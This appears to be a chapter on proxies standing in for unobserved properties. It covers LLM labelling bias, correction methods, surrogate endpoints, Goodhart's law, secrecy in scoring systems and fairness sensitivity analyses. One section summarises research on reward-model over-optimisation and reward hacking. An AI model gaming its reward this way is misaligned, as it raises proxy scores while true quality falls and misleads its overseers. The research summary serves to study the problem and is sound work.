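Suppose 1,000 complaints include 100 that accuse local officials. The officials pass on 20 percent of the accusations to their superiors and 60 percent of the other complaints, a gap of 40 points. A language model finds every accusation but also labels 50 other complaints as accusations, so it is 95 percent accurate. If officials pass on those 50 complaints at the usual rate of 60 percent, the gap calculated from the model's labels is 27 points. If the 50 are angry complaints that officials never pass on, the calculated gap is 50 points.

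Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, found a similar spread in 1,412 real complaints from China. Using experts' labels, they estimated that complaints about wrongdoing by officials at one level of government had 65 percent lower odds of being passed on. When they used labels from three older language models, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, which agreed with the experts about equally well, the estimated reduction ranged from 32 to 85 percent depending on the model.

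Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues that models used for measurement need to pass an additional test, stability. A measurement is *stable* if all the models that the same training and testing procedure would accept give about the same value for each case, in every setting where the quantity keeps its meaning. Žliobaitė trained two simple models to estimate air temperature from partly different sets of chemical sensors. They had similar errors on the training data and on data from a later period, and were about equally well calibrated and equally sensitive to noise. Yet the difference between their estimates varied systematically with the true temperature. Someone studying how pollution or illness changes with temperature could therefore get different answers depending on which model they used.

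Žliobaitė chose the sensors to demonstrate this instability, so the example shows that it can occur but not how often. Repeating an analysis with a different, equally accurate model is an easy way to check for instability. Agreement between the results is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both models may have learned from the same biased labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers can correct for prediction errors if they measure the outcome directly in a small sample. One method is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. To estimate the average wealth of 10,000 villages, a researcher would take these steps:

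1. Choose 400 villages at random and survey them.
2. Predict the wealth of all 10,000 villages with a model that somebody trained on other data.
3. Average the predictions for the 9,600 villages without a survey. Suppose the result is 52.
4. In the 400 surveyed villages, subtract the surveyed wealth from the predicted wealth and average the differences. This average is the *rectifier*. Suppose it is 4.
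5. Subtract the rectifier from the average prediction, which gives 48.

The result is valid however poor the model is, because the survey measures the model's average error directly. A better model makes the result more precise. Suppose true wealth has a standard deviation of 20 points. The survey alone would then have a standard error of 20/√400, or 1 point. If a calibrated model explains half the variance, its predictions and its errors each have a standard deviation of 14.1 points, and the standard error of the combined estimate is

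√(14.1²/400 + 14.1²/9,600) = 0.72

To reach this precision without the model, the researcher would have to survey about 770 villages.

A bad model can make the result less precise than the survey alone. If the predictions varied as much as true wealth but were unrelated to it, the standard error would rise to about 1.4. In *Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data*, Gronsbell, Gao and colleagues (2026) analyze a version of the method that averages the predictions over every case. They show that when it is used to estimate an average, the predictions improve precision only if their covariance with the true values is more than half their own variance. Newer versions give less weight to poor predictions. Gronsbell and colleagues propose one that, in large samples, is never less precise than the survey alone.

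The same approach works for slopes and for the effects of programmes. To estimate a programme's effect, the researcher needs surveys from random samples of places with the programme and places without it, so that the rectifier can capture errors that the programme itself causes. Pettersson and colleagues object that such surveys are often too expensive. Many of the household surveys used to build wealth maps in Africa depended on American aid, which the US government cut in 2025.

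The surveyed villages also need to be chosen at random. If surveyors visit only villages near paved roads, the rectifier will reflect the model's errors only in those villages. Even with a random sample, the correction can't account for the difference between an asset index and poverty.

Proctor, Carleton and Sum recommend *multiple imputation*, an older method that also needs some true measurements. The researcher uses the true measurements to generate several plausible values for each missing one, repeats the analysis with each set of values, and widens the margin of error according to how much the results differ. In their satellite regressions, this raised the average share of confidence intervals that contained the right coefficient from under 25 percent to over 90 percent. The method worked much less well when the true measurements came from regions far from the places under study.

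### Several imperfect labels and no true ones

Egami and Shin's method needs no gold-standard sample. It uses at least three sets of imperfect labels, for example from three language models. If each label is yes or no, three labellers can produce eight patterns of answers. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 100 percent, so only seven can vary freely. There are also seven unknowns: the true share of accusations, and a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each labeller. If the labellers make their errors independently, the researcher can work out the seven unknowns from the seven shares. The researcher must also assume that at least one labeller answers yes more often for real accusations than for other complaints, because otherwise the researcher could not tell which group is which.

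Once the researcher knows a labeller's error rates, each label (1 for yes and 0 for no) can be replaced with

(label − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, a yes becomes 1.29 and a no becomes −0.14. These values make little sense for a single complaint, but they average exactly 1 among real accusations and 0 among other complaints. This is the same as dividing the difference in flagged fields by 0.7. The full method combines the corrected values from several labellers so that small mistakes in the estimated error rates largely cancel.

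The weak point is the assumption that the models' errors are independent. If three language models all take sarcasm literally, their shared mistake will look like the truth. Egami and Shin therefore require independence only among texts with the same recorded features, such as length, difficulty or the content captured by embeddings. They also advise using models from different families and varying the prompts. With four or more sets of labels, researchers can check whether the patterns in them fit the assumption, but a good fit does not prove that the errors are independent.

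In a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, the errors were independent by design. With three sets of labels, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94.8 percent of the time. When the researchers instead treated the majority vote of the same labels as correct, the intervals contained the true value 1.8 percent of the time.

The Chinese complaints were a harder test because nobody knew whether the language models' errors were independent. The method estimated a 57 percent reduction in the odds, compared with 65 percent from the experts' labels. When the researchers resampled the complaints 500 times, the method's intervals contained the experts' figure 86 percent of the time. Intervals based on a single language model's labels did so between 15 and 57 percent of the time. A method related to prediction-powered inference, which used 500 of the experts'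 labels, had intervals that did so 98 percent of the time. Egami and Shin recommend collecting at least a few true labels when there is serious doubt that the errors are independent.

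## What happens when decisions treat the prediction as the property?

A researcher who treats predictions as data may publish a wrong estimate. When an employer, hospital or school does the same, the predictions affect whom it hires, treats or dismisses. These decisions can also weaken the link between the proxy and the property.

### Choosing the highest scores

The simplest way to use a score is to pick the people at the top. Suppose the hiring company's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with how well applicants would do the job, and both follow a bell curve. If we measure both in standard deviations above the average, applicants with a score of *s* have an average performance *P* of

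E[*P* | *s*] = 0.7 × *s*

Applicants who score 3 are therefore, on average, only 2.1 standard deviations above the mean at the job itself. A score that high usually reflects both ability and errors in the applicant's favour, and the errors don't improve job performance. Individual performance varies around 2.1, so only about one in ten of these applicants is 3 or more standard deviations above the mean.

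The shortfall grows with the score, from 0.3 at a score of 1 to 0.9 at a score of 3. If the company knew the correlation, it could correct its expectations by multiplying every score by 0.7, but the applicants' ranking would stay the same. If it hired the 100 highest scorers out of 10,000 applicants, only about a quarter of them would be among the 100 best workers.

In this example, being more selective still gives the company better workers. That can change if the scores contain a few very large errors. Suppose the software misreads 50 of the 10,000 résumés and gives a score of 3 to each of these applicants, who would be average at the job. The correlation across all applicants falls only from 0.70 to 0.68. The table shows the average performance of the people hired, in standard deviations.

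| Number hired | No misread résumés | 50 misread résumés |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| 500 | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| 200 | 1.69 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 1.87 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 2.02 | 0.62 |

With the misread résumés included, the top 50 are worse workers on average than the top 1,000, because about 37 of the 50 are there by mistake. The overall correlation alone would give little warning of this.

### Suppressing a warning sign

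Doctors often go further and try to change the proxy. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with many extra, mistimed heartbeats were unusually likely to die suddenly. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports an almost fourfold increase in their risk of cardiac death. New drugs could suppress the extra beats, so doctors reasoned that they would also prevent deaths. According to NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), many thought the benefit so obvious that a trial would be unethical. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took the drugs.

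The extra beats were a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs improved survival. It randomly assigned 1,498 heart attack survivors to a placebo or to one of two drugs, encainide and flecainide, after confirming that the drugs could suppress the patients' extra beats. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early.

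Extra heartbeats can predict death even if removing them saves nobody. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 heart attack survivors have badly damaged hearts. Extra beats occur in 80 percent of these patients and 20 percent of the others. Within a year, 20 percent of the patients with badly damaged hearts die, compared with 2 percent of the others. Within each group, the death rate is the same for patients with and without extra beats.

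| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra beats | 320 | 35 | 11% |
| No extra beats | 680 | 21 | 3% |

The extra beats are a useful warning because they are more common in damaged hearts. But a drug that removed the extra beats would leave the damage as it was, and 11 percent of the 320 patients would still die. If the drug also caused a fatal heart rhythm in 5 percent of the people who took it, their death rate would rise to about 15 percent.

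Something similar may have happened in CAST. Flecainide slows the electrical signals that make the heart contract (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*). In tissue short of blood, slower signals can circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm.

A model that used extra heartbeats to predict death could have been accurate for untreated patients. The mistake was to assume that patients whose extra beats had been suppressed by a drug would be as safe as patients who never had them. The same mistake is easier to see in the stroke model, where a past colonoscopy raised the predicted risk, because no one would expect cancelling colonoscopies to prevent strokes.

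### When a surrogate can replace the outcome

Fleming and DeMets describe several reasons why a surrogate can mislead. It may not be part of the process that kills patients. The disease may kill in several ways, and the drug may affect only the one that the surrogate reflects. Another drug might help in a way that the surrogate doesn't reflect, so that a trial underestimates its benefit. Most important, in their view, a drug may have unintended effects unrelated to the disease.

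In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for judging whether a surrogate can replace the outcome in a trial. Essentially, the surrogate must correlate with the outcome and capture the treatment's whole net effect on it. Researchers can usually check the correlation easily. To check the second requirement, they need trials that also measure the outcome, and they use surrogates to avoid that expense. A 2024 reporting guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

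Patients with better values of a surrogate may live longer even if treatments that improve it don't extend life. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that candidate surrogates usually predict outcomes when researchers compare patients, but less often when they compare treatments. Whether to prescribe a drug depends on the comparison between treatments.

Cholesterol can work as a surrogate for one treatment and fail for another. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials in which various treatments lowered cholesterol by an average of 10 percent. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, and total deaths rose by 1 percent. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and total deaths by 30 percent. A hospital therefore can't validate cholesterol as a surrogate for every treatment, because its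 validity depends on how a treatment lowers cholesterol.

The answer can also depend on the patients. Karakasis and colleagues accept the result of CAST but object to applying it to every patient with structural heart disease. Most of the trial's patients joined within 30 days of a heart attack, and over a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow to the heart. Some later studies found no excess deaths among people with stable coronary disease who took flecainide. Doctors chose who got the drug in those studies, so the patients who took it may have been healthier to begin with. Karakasis and colleagues call the evidence too weak to change practice.

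### When people are paid for the proxy

The patients in CAST had nothing to gain from a lower count of extra beats. But when money or jobs depend on a proxy, people have a reason to change it themselves.

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared an outbreak of plague and paid rat catchers for every dead rat. When the corpses became a nuisance, they offered everyone one cent per tail instead. Residents handed in thousands of tails. But people soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents started breeding rats for the bounty. After the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

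*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) treats this as an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. It holds that a pattern in past data tends to break down when people use it to control something. For example, the amount of one financial asset may track spending in the economy, but if a government restricts that asset, banks and traders can switch to others. Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

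John and colleagues prefer the term *proxy failure* for any divergence, even a partial one, between a proxy and its goal. In their account, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for it. Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and some ways of raising it serve the goal less well than others.

Suppose an hour of ordinary teaching adds one point to pupils' learning and one point to their test scores, while an hour of practising old test papers adds two points to their scores and nothing to their learning. A teacher with ten spare hours who wants pupils to learn will spend them on teaching, which raises both by ten points. A teacher whose job depends on the scores has a reason to spend those hours on old papers instead, which raises scores by 20 points but adds nothing to learning. If only some teachers do this, the scores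 also become a worse guide to which of them teach well.

A proxy can fail without anyone deliberately cheating. John and colleagues describe addiction as a failure of this kind, in which the brain chemical dopamine serves as a proxy for how valuable an activity is. Some drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain learns to value taking them regardless of their effect on the person's health. The police records in the urn model also diverged from the true crime rates, although the officers were only going where the software sent them.

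Pressure on a proxy doesn't always make it fail. Schools may give ever higher grades, but the grades remain informative if better pupils still get better ones. Some signals in nature can't be faked because they depend directly on the quality they indicate. Competition can also discipline the regulator, as when a firm loses business because it rewards its staff for the wrong things. John and colleagues expect proxies to fail more often in more complex systems, but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this.

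### Is the proxy or the goal at fault?

Fernández-Dols (2024) replies to the paper in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, arguing that it is usually a mistake to call proxies successes or failures. Goals such as justice are abstract and mean different things to different people, so no single measure can capture them. On this view, a proxy "succeeds" as long as a society is willing to keep up the illusion that it is achieving the goal. Fernández-Dols blames the events in Hanoi on the impossible goal of building a new France in the tropics, and sees counting dead rats as only one part of that doomed project.

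This is a useful warning about goals such as good teaching, where people may disagree about a measure because they want different things from schools. It is less convincing about the rats, because the officials wanted fewer of them, whatever else they wanted, and paying for tails gave people a reason to breed more. John and colleagues answer their critics that a proxy can fail only relative to a particular regulator, goal and group of agents. In this case, the bounty failed for the officials even though it worked well for the breeders.

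Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* that, even when the goal is clear, making a proxy easier to read can make it less faithful to what it represents. The change from rat corpses to tails, for example, made the proxy easier to handle and count but removed the proof that the rat was dead.

### Language models and reward models

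Training a language model against a reward model's scores combines selection with adaptation, because the language model produces many answers and training adjusts it in whatever way raises its scores.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens as this pressure increases. They needed to know the true quality of every answer, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They then trained proxy reward models on its judgements. One way they applied pressure was *best-of-N* sampling, in which a language model writes *N* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

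They measured pressure by the *KL divergence*, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. Keeping the best of 16 answers gives a divergence of about 1.8, and keeping the best of 8,192 gives about 8. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gain in the gold score under best-of-N sampling followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *α* and *β* are positive constants fitted to the results. The gold score rises until *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and then falls. This decline is called *over-optimisation*, and it resembles the hiring company getting worse workers by being too selective. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself, followed a different formula and needed a larger divergence to reach its peak. Penalising the model for moving away from its original answers did not measurably improve the gold score that it could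 reach at a given divergence.

Later researchers tried to delay or prevent the decline by combining several reward models or using deliberately pessimistic scores, and both methods can reduce the damage. In 2025, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed that *reward hacking* occurs when a proxy is correlated with the true reward for the original model's behaviour, but optimising the proxy makes the true reward worse. This definition also fits the other cases here.

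Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more pressure a reward model can withstand if developers train it on more human judgements. Let *M* be the number of pairs of answers that people have compared, *K* the limit on the KL divergence, and *σ* the standard deviation of true quality among the answers. Let *p* be the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If true quality follows a bell curve and varies independently between answers, the average improvement can't exceed

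*σ* × √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

The limit that depends on *M* comes from a selection problem. A set of *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different answers, and it provides no information about the rest. The best of *n* draws from a bell curve is at most √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly with *n*. If every answer is relevant, so that *p* is 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises this ceiling by 37 percent, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

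The researchers tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that each could reach. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, based on √(log *M*), explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0 percent for a curve based on log *M* and 57.1 percent for one based on *M*. Because the first two curves fit almost equally well, the experiment is better evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

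Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a tighter limit would waste the data and a looser one would risk over-optimisation. But they found each proxy's peak from the gold scores, which developers don't have in practice. The gold scores also came from another reward model, so the experiment tested only how well the proxies matched that model. People's approval may differ from its scores, and an answer that people approve of may still be wrong.

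### Scores that people have to disprove

The people who choose a proxy often know its flaws. The blog post *How proxies fail* (mathbabe, 2013) describes how an organisation can lose that knowledge. At first, staff discuss the flaws and decide to use the proxy anyway. Over time they forget those discussions, or new staff arrive who weren't part of them. By then their pay may depend on the proxy, and they come to treat it as the thing they care about. Someone with a bad score then has to prove it wrong.

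The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program sold by the company SAS. EVAAS used standardised test results to estimate how much progress each teacher's pupils had made compared with other pupils in the state. The district used test results as a proxy for learning, and estimated progress as a proxy for the quality of teaching. It could dismiss teachers over low scores, but SAS kept its equations and code secret, so teachers had no way to check their scores.

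Several teachers and their union sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court allowed them to pursue the claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. The district accepted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct one in a teacher's score, because recalculating it could change other teachers' scores. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

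The court rejected a separate argument that the scores measured teaching too poorly for the district to use them at all. The Constitution allows governments to use imprecise tools, so a loose connection between the scores and good teaching was enough. The teachers made progress on whether anyone could check the calculation, but not on whether it measured the right thing. If SAS had published all its code, teachers could have confirmed that their scores were calculated correctly, but they would still have had no evidence of how well the scores reflected their teaching.

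### What secrecy can hide

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, explain why institutions may prefer proxies that outsiders can't examine. A *principal-agent problem* arises when one party acts on behalf of another but has different interests and knows more about its own actions. In their account, the public is the principal, and the agents are government bodies, as well as private firms that make decisions regulated in the public interest, such as hiring and lending.

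These agents can fail the public when they choose a proxy. A cheap or convenient proxy saves them money, but most of the harm from its errors falls on the people it misjudges. Agents may also work hardest to prevent the errors that others are likely to blame them for. People notice when a court releases a defendant who then commits another crime, but few notice when it detains someone who would have caused no trouble. An agent that has chosen a poor proxy has a further reason to keep the details secret.

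Cofone and Strandburg argue that automation moves discretion to whoever designs or buys the system, so it doesn't remove human bias from such decisions. In their example, Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, they blame the bias on the company's past hiring data, but Isley and colleagues pointed out that missing inputs could also explain it. An outsider would need to know about the labels and the inputs to tell which explanation was right, and secrecy can hide both.

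Institutions often defend secrecy by saying that people would otherwise game the system. Cofone and Strandburg argue that publishing a fact about a system makes gaming a serious threat only if four things are true:

- The proxy is loose enough to leave room for gaming.
- The published fact concerns something that people can change about themselves.
- Changing it is worth the cost to them.
- The change improves their score without making them more deserving.

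Much of what institutions keep secret fails this test. People can't change their age, their criminal record or the data a developer used to train a model. So fear of gaming would be a weak reason for DWP to withhold its description of the training data for the model that scores requests for benefit advances. Teachers in Houston already knew that higher test results would help them, so they could practise old papers with students without seeing any equations.

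The other common defence is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg find this argument weak when an agency builds a system itself or pays a company to design one, because the public has already paid for the invention. They give it more weight when an agency buys a ready-made product, as Houston did. Even then, the company could show the details to an oversight body without revealing them to competitors.

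Cofone and Strandburg suggest requiring an institution to disclose more about its system if the system makes many more errors for one social group, or errs much more often in one direction than the other, unless the institution can justify the pattern. This would shift some of the burden of proof away from the person with the bad score. Their argument is legal, and they offer no new data on how often institutions use secrecy in this way.

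The proposal also depends on what counts as an error. An institution that compares predictions with a biased label can report similar error rates for every group while badly misjudging one of them. An auditor who checked the health-care algorithm against actual costs would have found little difference in its errors for Black and white patients, and would have had little reason to investigate further.

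## How can the gap be detected when the property is never observed?

Testing a model against its own labels can't reveal errors in those labels, so detecting the gap requires evidence or assumptions from outside the labels. The oracle test can help identify what to look for, but it can't measure the size of an error.

### Testing a model on other outcomes

Organisations often record several outcomes that relate to the same property. A court, for example, may have records of missed hearings, new arrests and new arrests for violence. In *outcome cross-validation*, developers train a model on one proxy and test it against other proxies that experts consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues regard good results across all of them as evidence that the first proxy is suitable. Obermeyer's team used this method to test a model trained on health-care costs against chronic conditions.

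Hospital records provide a second outcome for checking the Allegheny County child-welfare model. *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020) linked the county's records to those of Pittsburgh's children's hospital. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate*, children with high scores had abuse-related injuries at a rate of 2.0 per 1,000, compared with 0.2 for children with low scores. The researchers also looked for a link between the scores and cancer, which maltreatment doesn't cause, and found none. Such a link would have suggested that high scores simply identify children who are often in hospital.

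Medical records come from outside the child-protection agency, but a doctor still has to decide whether an injury is a sign of abuse. If doctors and investigators both suspect poor parents more readily, the medical and agency outcomes will agree partly because of this shared bias.

Outcome cross-validation can't detect a bias that all the outcomes share. Suppose the cost of a patient's care (*L*₁) and the number of diagnoses on file (*L*₂) both depend equally on the patient's need (*P*), access to care (*S*) and chance:

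*L*₁ = *P* + *S* + *e*₁

*L*₂ = *P* + *S* + *e*₂

If two outcomes are each the sum of medical need, access to care and random error, and these parts are unrelated and vary by the same amount, a model that captures only need will have a correlation of 0.58 with each outcome. So will a model that captures only access, although its correlation with need is zero. Testing the models on both outcomes therefore gives no reason to prefer the first. An outcome with a different source of error would help, such as blood tests from a random sample of people.

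Statisticians sometimes look for shared errors in the pattern of agreement between several imperfect measures. Egami and Shin suggested this for labels from language models, and medical researchers do it with diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) examined how well it works in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. They simulated 504,000 data sets, each with four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, and then analysed the data as if all four tests made independent errors.

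This analysis overestimated the share of sick patients that the first two tests detect, typically by about 9 percentage points and sometimes by as much as 40. Three standard checks gave some warning of a poor fit in 65 to 74 percent of the data sets, but they correctly identified the first two tests as the pair with shared errors only 10 to 12 percent of the time. They wrongly pointed to the other two tests 50 to 65 percent of the time. This is probably because the analysis treats the first pair's shared errors as the disease, which makes the other two tests look like the pair with shared errors.

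The method may still be better than nothing. Another simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming independent errors was much better than treating one imperfect test as perfect, which is the mistake developers make when they assume that a label equals the property.

### How wrong would the labels have to be?

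In a *sensitivity analysis*, researchers calculate how much label error would overturn a conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for the dispute over COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. ProPublica had found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white defendants. A popular explanation was that these gaps arose only because re-arrest was more common among Black defendants. On that explanation, the gaps should disappear if both groups in fact reoffended equally often.

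The researchers call people who reoffend without a new arrest "hidden recidivists." For simplicity, they assume police make no false arrests and all hidden recidivists are white. One can also read the number of hidden recidivists as the extra share of white reoffenders who escape arrest. In the COMPAS data, Black and white defendants would have reoffended equally often if 12 in every 100 white defendants were hidden recidivists.

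The effect depends on how the tool had scored those 12. Suppose, in figures close to the real ones, that police re-arrest 40 of 100 white defendants. The tool had rated 19 of these 40 as low-risk and 14 of the other 60 as high-risk, so the recorded false negative rate is 48 percent and the recorded false positive rate is 23 percent. If *h* of the 12 hidden recidivists had a high-risk rating, the true rates are

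false positive rate = (14 − *h*) / (60 − 12)

false negative rate = (19 + 12 − *h*) / (40 + 12)

| Hidden recidivists with a high-risk rating | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 29% | 60% |
| 4 of 12 | 21% | 52% |
| 12 of 12 | 4% | 37% |

White defendants already had the lower false positive rate and the higher false negative rate, so in the first row one gap with Black defendants narrows and the other widens. In the last row, the reverse happens. In the middle row, both gaps widen, and no value of *h* narrows both. Fogliato and colleagues found that most ways of distributing the hidden recidivists made the disparities larger than recorded, and that none equalized both error rates across the groups.

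The calibration that COMPAS's defenders had cited was also sensitive to label error. If 4 percent of white defendants were hidden recidivists, the scores might fail a test of calibration for reoffending, and at 7 percent they would fail however the hidden recidivists were distributed. On a different test, which treats each of the ten score levels separately, 20 hidden recidivists were enough to make the scores fail if all 20 had a score of 8. When the researchers ruled out such a concentration, the scores failed with 30 hidden recidivists spread over scores 6 to 8.

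Label error can also make a fair tool look unfair. A risk tool built from Pennsylvania sentencing records appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. But if 6.9 percent of white reoffenders (1,001 people) had gone undetected, the scores could have been calibrated for actual reoffending. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores to remove the apparent bias would have been a mistake.

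The method's main weakness is that its ranges can be too wide to use. COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.69 for both groups. If 12 percent of white defendants were hidden recidivists, the true AUC for that group could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84. The calculation also can't show which group has more hidden recidivists. Assuming that the hidden recidivists are white is reasonable for drug offences, but Fogliato's later study of FBI data found that violent white offenders were more likely to be arrested than violent Black offenders.

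*The Fragility of Fairness* describes software that calculates such ranges automatically and allows for several faults in the data at once. The paper also examines 14 datasets often used in fairness research for three faults: proxy labels, missing parts of the population, and other policies that affect the outcome, such as a bank's interest rates, which affect who can repay a loan. Every dataset had at least one of these faults, and about 60 percent had all three.

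Small faults in the data could make a fairness result meaningless. One model was trained on an income dataset to have equal error rates in two groups. With up to 5 percent of labels wrong and up to 5 percent of the population missing, the true difference in error rates could be as large as the measure allows. The most robust comparisons were of how often each group gets a favourable prediction, since they don't use the label, and the most fragile were of how often a given prediction turns out to be correct.

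Extra assumptions narrow the ranges, but they can also create false confidence. In the COMPAS data, the researchers also assumed that, among reoffenders of the same race, escaping arrest is unrelated to a person's characteristics. This reduced the range for the false negative rate to a single number. Arrest rates differed greatly between Memphis and Nashville, which is a reason to doubt the assumption. The researchers advise analysts to begin with as few assumptions as possible, so that they can see which ones produce the result.

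Guerdan and colleagues give a similar warning about artificial data, in which researchers invent the property and then add errors to the label. Such data show whether a method handles the errors its designers imagined, but real errors may differ.

### Testing for a specific wrong target

People sometimes suspect that a model is predicting a particular property it shouldn't. A law school might worry that its admissions model simply identifies white applicants, or a clinic that its test for depression detects anxiety. For these cases, Coston proposes a statistical test of *discriminant validity*, the part of construct validity that requires a measure not to track some other property instead.

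The test uses two kinds of recorded outcome. *Permissible proxies* are reasonable stand-ins for the property, such as grades and bar exam results for success at law school. An *impermissible proxy* is something the model should not be predicting, such as race. Race may correlate with true success because of past injustice, so even a valid model may predict it to some extent. Coston therefore requires only that the model predict the permissible proxies better than the impermissible one. The procedure is as follows:

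1. Choose the permissible and impermissible proxies and set aside a random part of the data.
2. Use that part to convert the model's score *s* into a probability for each outcome, with the formula 1/(1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)). The numbers *a* and *b* are fitted separately for each outcome, so that a score designed to predict grades also gets a fair chance to predict race.
3. In the remaining data, calculate the *loss*, or penalty for error, of every prediction. One common choice is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It is 0.11 if that probability was 90 percent and 2.3 if it was 10 percent.
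4. Test whether the losses for the impermissible proxy are higher than those for the permissible ones.

With one permissible proxy, let *D* be a person's loss for the impermissible proxy minus their loss for the permissible one. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the model predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well:

E[*D*] ≤ 0

The model passes if differences at least as favourable as those in the data would have a low probability under this hypothesis, usually 5 percent or less.

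With several permissible proxies, the analyst ranks each person's losses from lowest to highest. If there are three permissible proxies and the model predicts all four outcomes equally well, the impermissible outcome should have an average rank of 2.5. The analyst then shuffles the losses within each person many times to see how often chance alone would produce an average rank as high as the real one. This test is looser than Coston's definition, which requires the model to predict every permissible proxy better than the impermissible outcome. If race is the impermissible outcome, a model that predicts it worse than two of the proxies but better than the third could have an average rank of 3 and pass.

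A failed test doesn't show that a model is invalid. The procedure keeps the chance that an invalid model passes low, but it doesn't limit the chance that a valid model fails, which could happen because the sample is small. Coston recommends collecting more data first. If the model still fails, the developers should reconsider what they are trying to predict rather than keep adjusting the model until it passes.

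### Law students and defendants

Coston tried the test on records of American law students. A simple model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The table shows how well the model's scores ranked students on each outcome.

| Outcome | Status | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | Permissible | 0.63 |
| Final grades | Permissible | 0.65 |
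| Passing the bar exam | Permissible | 0.76 |
| Gender | Impermissible | 0.50 |
| Race (white or not) | Impermissible | 0.89 |

The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7 percent of students and the best-predicted for 2.4 percent. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent. Coston also tested a model trained to hide race. Its scores had a correlation of 0.10 with race, lower than with any of the permissible proxies, but it also failed the test for race. Coston attributes this to information about race that remained in the scores and was recovered by the conversion in step 2.

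The failures could also have a simpler cause. In these data, 93 percent of students were white. If a score contained no information about race, step 2 would give every student a 93 percent chance of being white, and the average log loss would be

−0.93 × log(0.93) − 0.07 × log(0.07) = 0.25

For above-median grades, which half of students have, the same calculation gives 0.69, and a model with an AUC of 0.63 can't get far below that. Race would therefore have seemed easier to predict than grades even if the scores had revealed nothing about it. The AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, so the AUC of 0.89 is still good evidence that the first model's scores track race. The failed test is much weaker evidence that the scores of the model trained to hide race still track it. Comparing each loss with the loss from giving everyone the same probability would largely avoid this problem.

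Coston also tested COMPAS, with re-arrest as the permissible proxy and being under 25 or being Black as the impermissible ones. Researchers already knew that age and past offences account for much of what such tools can predict, so the age comparison checks whether COMPAS does more than identify young people. COMPAS clearly failed that comparison. It narrowly failed the one for race, with a p-value (the probability of a result at least this favourable under the null hypothesis) of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025, which was half the usual level because there were two tests.

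The age result may again partly reflect how few defendants were under 25. Even among the highest-scoring tenth of defendants, only a third were that young. The AUC was 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for age, which suggests a much smaller difference between the two than the test does.

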